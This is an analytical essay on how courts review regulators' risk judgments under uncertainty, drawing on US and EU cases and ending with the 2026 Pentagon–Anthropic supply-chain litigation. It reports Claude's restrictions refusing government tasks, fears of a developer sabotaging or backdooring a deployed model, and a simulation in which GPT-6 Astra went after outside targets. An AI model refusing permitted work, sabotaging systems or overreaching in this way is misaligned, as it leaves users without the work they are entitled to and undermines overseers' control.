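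Suppose a regulator's experts put the chance that a model contributes to a catastrophe at 2%, and the developer's experts put it at 0.1%. A court would probably uphold a ban if the regulator had studied the developer's evidence and explained why it was unconvincing. It would probably also uphold a decision to allow the model if the regulator had explained that equally well, because the court would not decide which estimate was right. An agency's victory in court is therefore weak evidence that its risk judgment was correct.

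State Farm also limits how an agency can use uncertainty. The US highway safety agency had scrapped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts because it was unsure that automatic belts would get more people to wear them. The Supreme Court said that an agency can't justify a decision just by reciting "substantial uncertainty". The agency must explain what the evidence does show. The Court also found that the highway safety agency hadn't explained why it didn't require airbags alone.

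### Lead, nuclear waste and media ownership

In 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered refiners to reduce the lead in gasoline. The law let it restrict additives whose emissions "will endanger" public health. Ethyl Corporation, which made lead additives, argued that the EPA therefore had to prove that the emissions caused harm. The EPA couldn't strictly prove this, because people also absorbed lead from food and old paint, and nobody could say how many of them would have been healthy without the lead from car exhaust.

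In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the order 5–4. The majority reasoned that a danger is a risk of harm, so the agency did not have to wait for the harm itself. The agency could draw conclusions from incomplete data, trends and theory, and the court would not demand "rigorous step-by-step proof of cause and effect". The majority also applied the logic of expected harm without using any figures, holding that a small chance of a great harm can endanger the public as much as a large chance of a small one.

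Later events supported the EPA. As refiners used less lead, the average amount in Americans' blood fell by more than a third between 1976 and 1980. The judges could not have known this, and the four dissenters had serious doubts about the evidence.

Two judges who voted for the EPA disagreed about how closely a court should examine the science. David Bazelon thought judges without technical training should focus on whether the agency had let critics challenge its evidence and had explained its decision. Harold Leventhal thought judges had to learn enough of the science to tell whether the explanation was reasonable. Leventhal's view seems better suited to AI, because a judge who doesn't know the rule of three might accept 10,000 tests without a failure as proof that a model fails less than once in a million uses.

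The Supreme Court was even more tolerant in *Baltimore Gas and Electric v. NRDC* (1983). The NRC, the nuclear regulator, had told its licensing boards to assess a new reactor's environmental effects on the assumption that its long-lived waste would release no radiation after burial. The country had no permanent burial site, so it had no record to support this assumption. The D.C. Circuit had rejected the assumption, but the Supreme Court unanimously upheld it. The Court said a court must generally be "at its most deferential" when an agency makes scientific predictions in its own field at the frontiers of knowledge.

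The Court had reasons to tolerate an estimate of zero, strange as that is for a risk nobody has measured. The NRC had discussed the uncertainty openly, and it was not using the assumption to choose or approve a burial site. It had also made deliberately pessimistic assumptions elsewhere in the same calculation, such as that all the radioactive gases in the used fuel would escape before burial. The ruling gives much less support to an agency that hides its doubts or relies on one optimistic figure.

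*FCC v. Prometheus Radio Project* (2021), a case about media ownership rather than safety, is the clearest recent statement that agencies can act without good data. The Federal Communications Commission had relaxed its limits on how many newspapers and broadcasters one company could own in the same area, predicting that this would probably not reduce the number of stations owned by women and minorities. The figures behind this prediction were patchy, and a lower court ordered the agency to find better ones. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed. The agency had repeatedly asked the public for evidence and received little, and the law governing agency decisions does not generally require agencies to commission new studies.

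An AI regulator could rely on Prometheus if it asked developers for data and they sent nothing useful. But the ruling would protect a regulator that relaxed its safeguards on limited evidence as much as one that tightened them.

### How much risk is "significant"?

Agencies are more likely to lose in court if they never ask how large a risk is. In 1978 the US workplace safety agency, OSHA, cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene causes leukemia at high exposures, but OSHA had little evidence about exposures below the old limit. Its policy was to assume that no amount of a carcinogen is safe and to set the lowest limit that industry could meet.

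The Supreme Court struck down OSHA's new benzene limit in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), known as the Benzene case. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for four of the five justices in the majority, said OSHA first had to show that workers more likely than not faced a significant risk under the old limit. OSHA had to show only that the risk probably existed, even if the harm was unlikely to happen to any given worker. For example, it could meet the test if it were 60% sure that exposed workers had a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying of leukemia.

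Stevens added that the requirement was not a "mathematical straitjacket". If a drink of chlorinated water had a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a fatal cancer, the risk would clearly be insignificant. If regularly breathing gasoline vapor had a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing someone, a reasonable person might well call the risk significant. He largely left the millionfold range between these odds to OSHA, which could also make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them. In 1987 OSHA reissued the same limit of 1 part per million, this time with a numerical risk assessment.

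Justice Thurgood Marshall objected in dissent that scientists sometimes can't determine the size of a risk, and that workers would bear that risk in the meantime. His objection is even stronger for AI, because the missing data might not exist until a catastrophe happens. However, the Court was interpreting one workplace safety law, and Congress could write an AI law that lets a regulator act on less evidence.

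Courts can overturn an agency's decision even when it rests on a numerical risk estimate, if the data behind the estimate are poor. In 1982 the Consumer Product Safety Commission banned urea-formaldehyde foam insulation from homes and schools after calculating that the foam could cause up to 51 cancers per million people exposed. A federal appeals court overturned the ban in *Gulf South Insulation v. CPSC* (1983). The commission had measured the formaldehyde in more than a thousand homes, but it had included many of them because their residents had complained. Its cancer estimate relied on a single experiment, in which 103 of about 240 rats developed tumors after breathing air with roughly a hundred times as much formaldehyde as a typical insulated home.

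The court was right about the homes. The commission had made much the same mistake as someone who estimates a model's everyday failure rate from tasks chosen because they are hard. The court's criticism of the rat experiment was weaker. It said that 240 animals were too few for a precise estimate and that 20 more or 20 fewer tumors would have changed the result drastically. But 103 out of 240 is 43%, with a margin of error of about six percentage points, and 20 fewer tumors would have made it 35%, which is outside that margin. The real weakness was extrapolating from very heavy exposure to very light exposure, which testing more rats at the high dose would not have fixed.

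### When an agency says it can't quantify

An agency may decide that it can't quantify something, but it has to respond if someone suggests a way to do it. In 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, required companies to disclose more about purchases of their own shares. It said it could not quantify many of the rule's economic effects, although business groups had proposed methods and data for doing so. In *Chamber of Commerce v. SEC* (2023), a federal appeals court held that the SEC had acted arbitrarily, partly because it had not properly answered these comments. The court gave the agency 30 days to correct the problem and threw out the rule when it didn't.

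This is consistent with Prometheus because the FCC had asked for evidence and received little, while the SEC had received suggestions and dismissed them. An AI regulator that relies on expert judgment should expect critics to send it quantitative models like SaferAI's. It could reasonably reject them, for example because SaferAI's human and simulated experts disagreed so widely about AI's effect on damage, but it would have to give its reasons in writing before anyone sued.

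A power company wanted to build a storage site for used fuel at its Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, and a local group asked the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to consider what a terrorist attack there would do to the environment. The NRC refused, partly because nobody could determine the probability of an attack, which it said would make any analysis meaningless.

In *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. NRC* (2006), a federal appeals court ruled against the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC had ordered nuclear plants to strengthen their defenses after the attacks of September 11, 2001, so it clearly did not consider the risk negligible. It could also study how terrorists might attack and how much radiation an attack would release without knowing how likely an attack was. The court concluded, "Precise quantification is therefore beside the point."

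This reasoning applies well to AI. A developer that spends heavily on monitoring its models for signs of sabotage can't easily claim that sabotage is too speculative to analyze.

After the local group won, the NRC carried out the study, concluded that an attack would have no significant effect on the environment, and let the project go ahead. The same challenge might fail today because in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court told judges to defer substantially to agencies about what an environmental review should cover.

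### Precaution in European law

Under the precautionary principle, EU law expressly allows officials to take protective measures while the existence or extent of a risk is still uncertain. *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002) is the leading case on how much evidence they need. In 1998 the Council, which represents the EU's national governments, banned farmers from feeding animals small doses of the antibiotic virginiamycin to make them grow faster. It feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass their resistance to bacteria in people, so that related medicines would stop working. Scientists had not established that this was happening, and the EU's own scientific committee had advised that there was no immediate risk.

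The EU's Court of First Instance upheld the ban. It held that officials can't act on "mere conjecture". They also can't insist on zero risk, because no product could meet that standard. They need as thorough a scientific assessment as the circumstances allow, and they may depart from their advisers' conclusion only if they give reasons of comparable scientific quality. The court found that the Council had done so by relying on some of the committee's findings and on a new experiment in which resistance passed between bacteria in live rats.

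The judges also distinguished the scientific question of how likely and how severe a harm is from the political question of how much risk is too much. Public authorities must decide the political question because scientists have no democratic mandate. British MPs made a similar argument about AI in November 2026.

If the European Commission used the AI Act to restrict a model because someone had imagined it shutting down a power grid, a court could fairly call that conjecture. The UK AI Security Institute's finding that GPT-6 Astra sometimes went after outside targets in a simulation would be a much better basis, even though, like the rat experiment, it doesn't give the probability of real harm.

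### Who decides what a risk law means?

Each of these cases depended heavily on how judges read the law. For forty years, American courts generally accepted an agency's interpretation of an unclear statute if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, although they may find the agency's view persuasive. They still defer to agencies on findings of fact and on policy. Congress can also leave some choices to an agency, for example by telling it to do what is "appropriate".

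Loper Bright therefore makes the wording of a future AI law more important. Suppose Congress let a regulator block any model that "will endanger" the public, and the regulator's experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 1%. A court would defer to the regulator on whether the estimate was credible, but would decide for itself whether a 1% chance counts as endangering the public. The ban could stand if the court followed Ethyl, but would fail, however good the estimate was, if the court thought the phrase meant that harm was probable.

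### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

In 2026 two courts had to review a risk judgment about an AI company, and the supposed risk included the company's own safety restrictions. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024 under terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic publicly refused on February 26. The next day the department's head, Pete Hegseth, announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk. He formalized the designation on March 3 under two statutes, so Anthropic had to challenge it in two courts.

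The government's evidence was mainly a four-page memo by Emil Michael, a senior official. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior in the middle of a military operation, and that the model might contain hidden biases or backdoors. He also objected that the company had insisted on its terms and criticized the department in the press, and that one of its executives had questioned the use of Claude in an operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) adds that media reports identified that operation as the January capture of Venezuela's president. Michael said the risk had gone from "potentially manageable" to "unacceptable" during the contract talks.

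Anthropic replied that it can't alter a model, shut it down or see how anyone uses it after delivering it to the military, and that the department tests every new version before deployment. The government produced no evidence to the contrary.

On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the California court ruled for Anthropic on nearly all of its claims. The statute in her case covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a military system. The government had by then conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, so its argument depended on whether it could trust the company. Lin found no articulable reason to expect secret sabotage from a supplier that had argued openly about its contract. In wording close to that of Baltimore Gas, the government asked her to be "most deferential" because it was making predictions within its own expertise.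 She answered that the designation would fail even with maximum deference.

Lin also compared the government's stated fear with its conduct. A few days before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to invoke a law that would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security. The day after the designation, Michael emailed the company that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a contract. Judges can use this kind of evidence without estimating the risk themselves. In the Diablo Canyon case, the court had inferred the opposite, that the NRC took terrorism more seriously than it admitted.

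In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite conclusion on September 25, by two votes to one. The statute in that case covers the risk that "any person" will sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it so as to "deny" its function. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a commentary by a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, the majority read "manipulate" as controlling a product skillfully and "deny" as declining to allow a function, and so treated a supplier's motive as irrelevant.

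On this reading, the majority found "ample support" for the designation. Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped government users from completing tasks. The dispute over the foreign operation had also left the department unsure whether Claude would work when needed. Anthropic can't change a model after delivering it, but the majority did not think this settled the matter. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority reasoned that the department can't keep using models "trapped in amber", and that Anthropic shapes each new version through training.

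The example of refusals that the government cited in California was weaker evidence than it sounds. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention ran into them in 2025 because it was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

The two courts disagreed about more than the definition of risk:

| Question | California court | D.C. Circuit |
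|---|---|---|
| Had the department considered milder measures? | Nothing in the record showed that it had | It could make a "clean break" to avoid delay, expense and uncertainty |
| Could it act before hearing Anthropic's side? | No, because it had not shown any urgency | Yes, because it had to move quickly and heard the company afterward |
| Did it punish Anthropic for its public statements? | Yes | No, it acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |

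On the last question, the majority relied on the order of events. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the department gave it a share of a $200 million contract in July 2025 and acted against it only when talks broke down. Lin pointed out that the contract restrictions were just as old. The department had accepted them for two years, and Michael's memo listed the company's statements to the press among the reasons the risk had grown. The memo makes Lin's explanation more convincing, because a company's criticism of its customer is little evidence of whether its software will work.

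### Was the disagreement about risk?

The courts disagreed mostly because they applied different statutes, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. There was almost no evidence that Anthropic would secretly sabotage the military's systems, while the chance that Claude would refuse some request was close to 100%. Neither court needed a more precise probability.

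Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, thought the broader law did not cover Anthropic either. She argued that words such as "sabotage" show that Congress was worried about deceptive, subversive acts, not about a contractor that openly enforces its terms. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, such a contractor poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation. She was disputing what the statute means, and under Loper Bright courts owe the government no deference on that question. The majority also interpreted the statute for itself, but CCIA notes that the majority called for "more deference" on national security assessments.

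That deference mattered most on the question of less intrusive measures. Both statutes require the department to determine in writing that such measures are not reasonably available. The majority was right that checking every contractor's use of Claude would have taken time. But excluding a supplier completely is nearly always faster than managing its risk, so if speed is a sufficient reason, the requirement hardly restrains anyone.

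The majority judges also seemed to count uncertainty about AI against Anthropic. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas said the model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Both descriptions are fair, but they apply equally to whatever model replaces Claude. Unpredictability might justify keeping all such models away from weapons, but it doesn't explain why one supplier is riskier than another.

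The same three judges had refused in April to suspend the designation while the case went on. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military procurement during a war. Anthropic had estimated its possible losses at hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, but the judges did not need a figure for the harm to the military.

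On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the head of the department "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case. Morse notes that the court has reversed rulings that favored the government in three major cases since 2018, which shows that it is willing to do so but not how often it does. If the court adopted Henderson's reading, it could strike down the designation without deciding whether Claude is reliable enough for military use.
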